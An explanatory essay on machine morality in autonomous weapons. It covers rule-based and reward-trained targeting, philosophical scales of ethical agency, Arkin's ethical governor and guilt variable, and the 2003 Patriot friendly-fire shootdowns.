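# Can AI systems in combat have morality? Rules, incentives and machine decisions to kill

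## What it would mean for a weapon to have morality

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human approval once a person has activated it. Simple examples have existed for decades, including landmines, ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and missiles that home in on radar transmitters. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans for a human to approve. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued since the 2000s about whether such machines can behave morally and what that would mean.

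Suppose an army sends an armed drone to destroy tanks on a road outside a town. The drone's camera picks up a tank beside a hospital, and the drone holds its fire. One observer calls this a moral act, while another calls it obedience, because an officer had forbidden attacks near hospitals. An engineer calls it arithmetic, because the penalty for hitting the hospital was larger than the reward for destroying the tank. Knowing how the drone came to hold its fire would help settle who is right.

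### Rules, rewards and constraints

The drone might be a rule-based system, which follows conditions and responses that people wrote. Suppose it is programmed to attack an object if it is a tank, inside the mission area and more than 500 metres from every site on the protected list, and otherwise to keep circling. An investigator can open the program, find the 500-metre condition and ask its author why it is there. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about unmanned military systems, the philosopher Colin Allen (2010) counts this as a strength of "top-down" design, because the ethical commitments are explicit in the rules and the same rules can be used to explain a decision afterwards.

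In a learned system, nobody writes the individual responses. Engineers might put the drone's software in a simulator, let it try actions and attach a number, the reward, to the results: say +10 for destroying a tank, −50 for hitting a hospital, 0 for holding fire. At first the software acts more or less at random. After each batch of trials, the training procedure adjusts the software's internal settings so that the actions which led to higher reward become more likely in similar situations. The objective is the quantity that this whole process pushes upwards, here the total reward over a mission. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), calls this kind of approach "bottom-up": the robot tries out courses of action, receives reward for the praiseworthy ones, and learns. (The rule-based drone has no such quantity inside it. Its purpose, destroying tanks, lies with the people who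 wrote the conditions.)

By the engineer's "arithmetic", if a missile has probability *p* of destroying the tank and probability *q* of hitting the hospital, the expected reward for firing is 10*p* − 50*q*, against 0 for holding fire. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, the expected reward is 8 − 10 = −2, so training favours holding fire. If the target is instead a rocket launcher worth 20 points, and the probabilities are the same, the expected reward is 16 − 10 = +6, so training favours firing, even if nobody intended that. The software may never compute this sum, but training tends to produce behaviour that scores well by it.

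A constraint, by contrast, rules out an action no matter how much it would add to the objective. The 500-metre condition is a constraint, so it applies however many tanks a strike would destroy. With the penalty of 50, destroying five tanks is enough to offset hitting one hospital. Engineers can raise the penalty to 5,000, but enough tanks would still offset it. They can also give a learned system a constraint by adding a separate check that blocks launches near listed sites.

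Both designs leave out whatever their designers didn't consider. If no one thought of ambulances, the rule-based drone has no rule about them, and the learned drone's training assigned them a value of zero.

### Three claims that people run together

"The drone behaved morally" can mean that its behaviour met a moral standard, in that it did what a decent person would have wanted. Anyone can check this by observing what the drone did, and both versions of the drone met the standard that day.

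It can also mean that the drone responded to the morally relevant facts. The relevant fact about a hospital is that it has patients in it. The rule-based drone does badly here because its software compares a position with a list of coordinates. If the staff moved the patients to a school last week, the drone spares the empty building and fires at a tank outside the school. If every hospital in the simulator had a red cross on the roof, the learned drone may have learned to hold fire when it sees a red cross, in which case an unmarked hospital gets no protection.

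The strongest reading is that the drone is a moral agent, meaning a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and be blamed for failing to. Whether any machine could be one is a long, separate debate, but a machine could satisfy the weaker readings even if it were not a moral agent.

Experiments have also found a gap between behaving well and responding to the right facts, though so far in language models (the software behind chatbots) and not in weapons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on moral problems in two experiments. The first used standard ethical vignettes from published datasets. The models generally did better than non-expert humans, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five dimensions of moral competence. For the second, the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the morally relevant details among irrelevant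 ones and left out loaded language that might have revealed them. Several models did significantly worse than the humans. MINT Lab's summary of the experiments, *Language Model Moral Competence*, suggests that standard tests may spare the models much of the moral reasoning by picking out in advance what matters. Kilov and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content.

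These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but the lesson about testing holds up better. A battlefield is much more like the second experiment than the first, because nobody points out which details matter. In a *Nature* paper that UAB (the University of Alabama at Birmingham) describes, the philosopher May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that proof of moral competence, rather than a record of acceptable answers, is likely to be the best evidence that a system will keep behaving well at scale. This matters for a weapon because its testers can try only a limited number of situations, and the enemy will create others.

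### Where a landmine, a missile and a soldier stand

Philosophers have tried to grade machines by how much morality is in them. The best-known scheme comes from James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), and it has four grades:

- An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
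- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are the cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground and the cash machine that checks an account before paying out.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's phrase is that it acts from ethics, and not merely according to ethics.
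- A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example.

A landmine is only an ethical-impact agent, since its pressure plate works the same way under a soldier, a farmer or a cow. A guided missile that only homes on heat or a radar signal is in the same category. If its makers add a mechanism that destroys it in the air when it loses its target, the missile becomes an implicit ethical agent, like the drone with the 500-metre condition. The soldier is a full ethical agent.

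The trained drone is harder to classify. Moor allowed that a machine might acquire ethical insight by training, but learning to avoid a 50-point penalty in a simulator falls far short of insight. The drone is probably an "implicit" ethical agent at most.

That leaves no examples of explicit ethical agents. In 2009 Moor thought sophisticated ones were still futuristic, but he recommended aiming for them, partly because armed drones were increasingly being used around civilians. He thought full ethical agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit ones not ambitious enough.

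Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* places machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. In *operational morality*, designers and programmers largely decide what behaviour is acceptable. Allen explains that this can work when a machine has few options and a relatively closed environment, because the designers can foresee the situations and specify the right response to each. *Functional morality* begins when the machine itself can, to some degree, detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly. It does not require the machine to understand or feel anything. Allen adds that he and Wallach did not intend sharp distinctions.

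Any morality attached to a landmine lies entirely with the people who designed and laid it. The missile with the self-destruct mechanism and the drone with its list both have operational morality. The soldier has full moral agency, which goes beyond both of Wallach and Allen's terms. Operational morality is good enough for the drone until something happens that the planners did not foresee, such as the patients moving to the school. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* places the need for functional morality at this point, where designers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs. A learned system may already be that unpredictable on its first day in service.

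Separate scales for autonomy and ethical sensitivity are useful because a machine can be high on one and low on the other. A missile that homes on radar finds a transmitter and flies to it without an operator, but nothing in its workings takes account of who is standing nearby. Allen thought in 2010 that machines in general were getting more autonomy, more options and less oversight, while relatively few people worked on ethical sensitivity. He complained that most machines then making harmful decisions had no way to take the harm into account.

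A weapon can be called "autonomous" whether or not it has morality. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take the US Department of Defense's definition as standard. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. They note that landmines meet this definition. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector, the example in the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), meets it too. Some scholars want a narrower definition, under which the weapon must be an "artificial agent" that can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that agency implies the ability to take responsibility for genuine choices, and that a definition requiring it would cover only machines from science fiction. The wider definition seems better for comparing cases because it leaves open whether a weapon can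 have morality.

### Amoral and immoral

Acting immorally means acting against moral reasons one can recognise, as a gunner does when he shells a hospital he knows is full of patients. A landmine is amoral even when it kills a nurse, because moral considerations play no part in what it does.

Moor speaks of unethical machines. He says, for example, that a computer has a built-in vice when a virus has made it send spam. But he is judging the machine's design and effects, and his remedy for a machine that goes wrong is to repair or reprogram it.

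People who say of a weapon that "it has no morality" may be making different complaints. They may mean that it does things no decent person would do, that nothing in the process that led to a strike had to do with anyone's welfare, or that the machine cannot be held guilty when a strike goes wrong. A drone could spare every hospital for a year with nothing in its software but a list of coordinates to avoid. The complaint about its workings would then be fair, but the complaint about its behaviour would not. Another drone could have elaborate software for weighing civilian harm and still not be something we can blame.

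*Warfare* begins its discussion of blame with the criminal law's requirement of a guilty mind (*mens rea*), which is absent when a machine acts. The entry treats today's weapons as tools, and the person who decided to switch one on as a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself. It acknowledges that blaming that person can seem unfair when the weapon does something they could not have predicted.

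### What the law of war asks for

Most of the debate takes its standard of behaviour from the law of war, particularly Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the rules. *Distinction* requires an attacker to aim only at combatants, fighters, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. *Proportionality* prohibits incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects that is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects, even when the target is lawful. The rule of *precautions in attack* requires the attacker to take all feasible measures to limit that harm.

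Distinction is mainly a matter of recognition. Telling a tank from a bus is a task for sensors and software, though a hard one in smoke or at a bad angle. Telling fighters from civilians requires judgement, because whether a man with a rifle is taking part in hostilities depends on what he is doing and why.

Applying the proportionality rule starts with estimating how many civilians are likely to be within reach of the blast. Someone must then judge whether that number is excessive, because the treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. For the rule on precautions, an officer can tick off steps such as checking the target again, choosing a smaller warhead or waiting an hour, but deciding whether a step was feasible also takes judgement.

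The tank beside the hospital is a lawful target, so the principle of distinction permits the attack, and its legality depends on proportionality. Someone made that judgement beforehand for both drones, so neither drone makes it itself. The planner who chose 500 metres made it for every tank and every hospital, whatever the tank was doing. The engineer who chose +10 and −50 valued one hospital at five tanks, quite possibly without noticing that this was a legal judgement.

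### Three questions for every case

For any weapon or military software of this kind, it helps to ask what people told the system to pursue, where moral considerations entered, if they did, and who supplied them. The rule-based drone was told to pursue tanks. Moral considerations entered through the 500-metre condition, and whoever wrote that condition and drew up the list supplied them. The learned drone was told to pursue total reward. Moral considerations entered through a penalty during training, and the engineer who set its size supplied them. Wallach wrote that the values in such machines are largely those of the engineers and designers, or of the companies they work for. In a war, the officers who choose where to send the drone also contribute their values.

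## Laws of war written as code: Arkin's ethical governor

The drone with the 500-metre condition had a single rule. In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to write a much larger part of the law of war as conditions that a program could check before a robot fired. The US Army Research Office paid for the work. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin proposed the project in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, though it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the result. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin called the goal an artificial "conscience", meaning a set of limits on what the robot may do.

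The main part of the design is the *ethical governor*, named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe bounds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as largely a "bolt-on" component between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Every lethal command must pass through it before reaching a weapon.

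### From command to permission

The process starts when the control software outputs a lethal command, such as bombing a group of soldiers. For the demonstrations, the researchers deliberately made this software crude, so it ordered an attack on every enemy it identified. No command in *U*, the set of unethical lethal responses, may reach the weapons. The governor replaces any such command with an acceptable alternative or with the "null response", which means doing nothing. Nobody can list the members of *U* in advance, so the governor has to check case by case whether a command belongs to it.

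One module of the governor turns sensor data, mission details and outside intelligence into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where commanders have authorised attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". Each identification comes with a level of certainty, and the robot may not attack if that level is below a threshold set before the mission. The module recomputes all the statements whenever a new command arrives.

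The governor then checks the statements against two sets of constraints, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its members may use force. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement, and each requires an attack on a certain kind of target. One prohibition protects cultural property and is written in logical form as *TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*. ("Discriminated" means the software has identified the target with enough certainty.) If both parts are true, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

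A single true prohibition blocks an attack. If no prohibition applies, the governor looks for at least one true obligation, and if it finds none, the robot still holds its fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist on this second condition because it ties every shot to an order that somebody gave. The whole test can be written in one line:

fire only if *D* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …) and *A*

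Here *D* means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, the *F*s are the prohibitions and the *O*s are the obligations. *A* means the robot can attack in a way that keeps collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) at an acceptable level. Throughout, the robot must also have authority to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and a person must have accepted responsibility.

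To settle *A*, the prototype searches through weapons and release positions, starting with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checking every position from which it would do so. It discards positions that break a prohibition, for instance because a hospital lies inside the blast radius. For the others it estimates the "carnage", a combined figure for casualties and damaged buildings, and keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is too high for a target of this importance, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, there is no attack.

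A small table defines when collateral damage is "too high," based on the target's military-necessity score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. The researchers described these entries as purely hypothetical.

### The tank again, with invented numbers

Suppose the drone outside the town now carries the governor. The numbers here are invented. The recognition software classifies a target as an enemy tank with a certainty of 0.94, above the threshold of 0.90. The tank is inside the kill zone, no cultural landmark is nearby, and the mission's rules of engagement include an obligation to attack enemy tanks in the kill zone.

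That leaves *A*. The tank has a necessity score of 2, which allows low collateral damage, and someone has defined "low" as at most one expected civilian death. The drone carries a bomb and a missile, either of which would destroy the tank from any of these aim points:

| Weapon | Aim point | Hospital inside blast area? | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | On the tank | Yes | not calculated | Breaks a prohibition |
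| Bomb | East of the tank | No | 5 | Over the limit |
| Bomb | South of the tank | No | 3 | Over the limit |
| Missile | Front of the tank | No | 0.8 | Within the limit |
| Missile | Rear of the tank | No | 0.4 | Lowest for the missile |

The program checks the bomb first. Its best remaining aim point has an expected toll of three deaths, and the limit is one, so the program moves down to the missile, where the best figure is 0.4 (an average of four deaths in ten such strikes). The governor permits the strike, and the drone fires at the rear of the tank. If the tank had scored 1, the missile would also have failed the test and the drone would have flown on.

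Now suppose the tank had scored 3, with a limit of four deaths. The bomb's three expected deaths are then acceptable, so the program selects the bomb and stops without considering the missile, which would also have destroyed the tank and would probably have killed nobody. The program minimises harm only among the positions for one weapon, and it tries the weapons in order of effectiveness. This is easy to miss because its designers describe it as minimising collateral damage. The rule on precautions seems to favour comparing all the weapons before choosing, and programmers could change the search to do that.

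### What happened in the simulator

Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and ran it in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The control software orders an attack, but the governor suppresses the command because the soldiers are in a cemetery, which the program lists as a cultural landmark where attacks are prohibited.

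In the second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The researchers had given the aircraft's missiles a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy and its 500-pound bombs a 90% chance. The rules don't prohibit attacking the convoy itself, and they oblige the aircraft to attack enemy convoys. The search discards bomb positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then finds one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the strike.

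A military lawyer might well approve that strike, but the judgement that the convoy was worth the risk to the taxi came from the table, and the people who filled it in knew nothing about the taxi. The researchers also supplied the kill zones, the landmarks, the weapons' damage radii and the necessity scores, and they assumed the aircraft could recognise its targets accurately. So the runs tested whether the program followed its own rules, and it did.

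### A variable called guilt

The governor acts before a shot, and another component, the *ethical adaptor*, adjusts a number that the team calls guilt after an attack. The robot compares the damage it can observe, or that troops on the ground report, with the damage the governor predicted. If the actual damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, guilt increases. Criticism from an operator can also raise it.

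The formula adapts a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, which estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. In the robot's version, guilt = *a* × (β − θ). The robot's own threshold is θ, and *a* is a scaling factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. The guilt-inducing power of the situation, β, is mainly a weighted sum of four quantities:

- friendly casualties, with an infinite weight
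- civilian casualties, with a weight of 1
- civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allowed, with a weight of 50
- damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed, with a weight of 25

In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The strike kills two civilians and badly damages a nearby building. The researchers count each kind of excess harm as one unit. With a medium-importance mission (*a* = 0.75) and no threshold to subtract, guilt rises by 0.75 × (2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 57.75. This exceeds the cut-off for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter then attacks a second target with a missile and again causes more civilian casualties than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission, though the helicopter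 can still do reconnaissance.

Arkin and colleagues call these weights arbitrary placeholders, so the structure of the formula matters more than the exact values. The two deaths contributed 2 of the 77 points inside the brackets, and the other 75 were added because the harm exceeded what the governor had allowed for. Deaths that it correctly predicted and accepted do not trigger the calculation. If the bomb in the convoy scenario had killed the people in the taxi as predicted, guilt would have stayed the same unless somebody complained. The scaling factor also reduces the points for harm on important missions. With *a* = 0.5, the same two deaths and damaged building would have produced 38.5 points.

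The mechanism shares some features with human guilt. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account, in which guilt follows from breaking moral rules, particularly when that hurts other people. The robot's variable responds to harm and reproach, and it makes a repetition less likely. But Arkin and colleagues state in a note that the robot does not experience guilt as a person might. It also cannot make amends, which is a large part of what guilt leads people to do. The mechanism might be better described as a safety cut-out that trips in stages. It is still useful, since a machine that has twice underestimated the harm from its weapons should probably not keep using them.

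The researchers had no comparable variable for compassion, partly because they found few models to work from. They argue that a robot that strictly follows the laws of war shows compassion anyway, because the treaties already require it towards civilians and the wounded. This can be true of the robot's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the robot cares. The argument also leaves out mercy beyond what the law requires, such as a soldier's decision not to shoot an enemy he is entitled to shoot. The governor would hold fire in that case only if somebody had written a prohibition, omitted an obligation or set a limit that stopped it.

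### Who put the morality in

The robot's task is to attack the enemies that its orders describe. Moral considerations enter through the prohibitions, the certainty threshold, the table of acceptable damage and the guilt cut-offs. All of these come from people: the diplomats who wrote the treaties, the officers who write the rules of engagement, whoever translates both into code, and the commander who sends the robot out.

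Arkin and colleagues wanted to make that chain visible. Before a mission, their "responsibility advisor" displays every obligation that authorises lethal force, with an explanation, and the operator has to accept them one by one by ticking a box. Changing the stored laws of war requires a special two-key permission. Only a human may override a prohibition, and the person who does so takes responsibility for it. The robot, on the other hand, must refuse an unlawful order. The idea had some support in an online survey that the project ran: Arkin reported that 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. (The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so this is a poor guide to public opinion. In the same survey, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in either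 open warfare or covert operations.)

The team also kept neural-network-style learning out of the governor so that people could still inspect its rules. In Wallach and Allen's terms, most of this is operational morality.

### Better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that robots can behave better in war than human soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfect. A robot need not protect itself, he argues, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It need not feel anger or fear. It may eventually have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from many sources much faster. It could also watch the human soldiers on its team and report what they do, which might be enough to make some of them behave better.

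Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He says this tendency probably contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

For the human side of the comparison, he relies heavily on a US Army mental health survey of troops in Iraq, the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. The survey team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Arkin lists all the figures below except the answers on torture, which come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

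| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

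About 10% reported that they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants.

These numbers support Arkin's point that training alone does not make soldiers keep the rules, but they are a weaker guide to whether a robot would do better. The survey recorded attitudes and admissions, much of it about torture, beatings and silence about comrades. The prototype flew an unmanned aircraft and decided whether to release weapons, and the 17% figure is the closest to that decision. A fair comparison would require the rate at which human pilots and drone crews attack the wrong people, and the same rate for machines in similar situations. Arkin gives no such rate for machines, and could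 not have had one around 2010.

Better leadership may prevent some of the human failures. A third of the marines and more than a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* describes a letter in which David Petraeus, the American general commanding the multinational force in Iraq, appealed to the troops' values. A letter may not achieve much, but a comparison of robots with human soldiers should include better leadership as an alternative.

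### A condition is only as good as the label

Many people first doubt the governor because it takes the hardest part, identifying the target, for granted. In the tank example, the recognition software was 94% certain. If that figure is accurate, about six in every hundred such identifications are wrong. Suppose this is one of the six, and the "tank" is a tractor with a family on it. The certainty is still above the threshold and the obligation to attack tanks applies, so the program looks for an aim point that spares the neighbours and the drone fires on the family.

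Surrender raises the same problem. If a known target has surrendered or been wounded, the algorithm has the robot notify friendly troops to take him prisoner. A programmer can easily write a condition called "target has surrendered", but it is hard to get a camera and software to recognize surrender when a man drops his rifle and raises his hands, and not when he is climbing over a wall.

Arkin and colleagues concede that accurate recognition was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but they assume it. They argue that machines can eventually exceed human performance with more sensors and more data, and that a robot can be patient in the meantime. It can approach, change its angle or wait, taking risks that few commanders would ask of a soldier. A commander can also raise the threshold to 0.99 and accept that the robot will let some lawful targets go.

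This is a good answer for a tank in open country with nobody under fire, but it works less well when the robot is protecting soldiers. Arkin and colleagues allow a robot to defend troops who are under attack, and those troops may die while it waits. A sharper picture also won't always show whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. Image recognition has improved enormously since the prototype, so the objection is probably weaker now for vehicles and buildings, but it still seems central to the argument when the targets are people.

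### What "near" means

Even if the robot recognised everything correctly, somebody would still have to turn the law into conditions. Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks this is much harder than Arkin's project suggests. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, he sorts the difficulties into three kinds.

Rules vary in how specific they are. A computer instruction specifies an exact condition and an exact action, while a moral rule such as "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without specifying any. The laws of war fall at various points between these extremes, and some forbid actions while others permit them.

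The law's wording is a separate difficulty. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. How restrictive this rule is depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", whose meaning varies with the norms of the community that uses it.

Schieman calls the last difficulty global reasoning, because rules have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously". Lawyers have generally taken this to prohibit assassination in wartime, though few readers would guess that from the sentence alone. In another of his examples, the first Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded. There was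 a military reason for this, since fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence, but the attacks went against the purpose of protecting the wounded. A soldier who reads both texts still can't tell from them which consideration should take priority.

The governor's prohibition on cultural property shows how much interpretation the coding involves. The text attached to it forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, but the coded condition is broader and forbids attacks on any target near a cultural landmark. Someone also had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark and how many metres "near" is. The hospital rule changed in a similar way. The treaty text forbids making hospitals the object of attack, whereas the program rejects any release position that would damage one, which turns what would otherwise be a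 proportionality judgement into a flat ban.

These choices were cautious, and caution may be Arkin's best answer to the vagueness of the law. Where a rule is vague, programmers can code the strictest plausible reading, though this prevents some lawful attacks. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic does not have to be deep because so much is already explicit. He is largely right about protected sites and kill zones. Caution does not solve the problem of proportionality, because the strictest reading would allow no civilian harm at all. Armed forces would be unlikely to accept that for every target, and once they allow some harm, someone has to assign it a number.

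Perhaps a weapon only needs to behave lawfully, without following the law in any deeper sense. Engineers could then train a system on examples of lawful and unlawful attacks instead of defining the law's terms in code. Schieman has some sympathy for this approach, since civilians would be better off if it worked. But he worries that the system would learn something that only resembles the ban on targeting civilians, with exceptions that nobody knew about until it met an unfamiliar case. He also argued that learned systems cope badly with situations unlike their training data. That was a judgement about the systems of the early 2020s and may be out of date, but his concern about hidden exceptions is less dated.

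## A rule-based weapon in combat: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which also follows rules that people wrote, has been used in combat since the Gulf War of 1991. In the first two weeks of the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and a set of launchers. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and a computer identifies the object by comparing its track with stored criteria. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of running the system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

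Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer at the company that built Patriot told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is much more crowded.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003 (2.48 the next morning in Kuwait), two British Tornado jets were flying back to the Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit the second one at 17,938 feet, just after its pilot had begun to descend. Both men aboard died instantly. The Royal Air Force held a Board of Inquiry, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. They allow a fairly full reconstruction:

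1. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado.
2. The computer checked the track against its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own. Programmers had based these criteria on the many types in use around the world, so they were very broad. The descending Tornado met them, and a symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery.
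3. The battery sent out an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. No answer came, and the lack of an answer was itself one of the criteria.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their rules of engagement let them fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they launched.

IFF should have given the Tornado two chances. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado's had a fault. The likeliest cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. (If the power had failed, the Tornado might not have answered in Mode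 1 either. The Board still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.)

The crew also couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery was cut off, not because it fired by itself.

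The Board's summary doesn't state which engagement mode the battery was in. It describes a crew who had to decide and then launched, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the track once the flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

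After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could still select a target but could not fire at it.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, an E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking the jets and reporting them as friendly. The Patriot system was also tracking them, but classified them as unknown, and it had not matched its tracks with the E-3's. It then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.

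There was no missile. In CNA's account, the system had misclassified the leading jet. Hawley attributes the report to a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, and thinks the interceptor's seeker looked for the supposed missile and found the jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described a summary of the investigation by Central Command, the US headquarters for the region. According to the summary, operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. Their agreement adds little evidence if the same interference, or the same classification rules, misled them all.

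The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so taking the launchers off standby amounted to an order to fire, and the system fired within seconds. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

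### Rules for a different war

The Tornado shootdown is the clearer example of correctly executed rules producing a terrible result. The aircraft's descent met the stored criteria, and the computer applied them as written. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the classification was wrong or the track was false, but automatic mode still worked as intended by firing once a launcher was ready.

The Board partly blamed the rules. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled.

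The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, attributed the problem to the conditions of the war. A largely automatic system, run by operators who trusted it, made sense against heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

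Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate). Over 41,000 flights, that gives about four false alarms. There were nine real missiles, so almost a third of all alarms would be false. With 9,000 missiles and the same number of flights, only about one alarm in 2,200 would be false, and a crew that fired at every alarm would nearly always be right. The actual figure for Iraq was two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements, or 18%, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

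Some people had foreseen these conditions. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army was very pleased with the results, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, and an officer on the investigating team later told him it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

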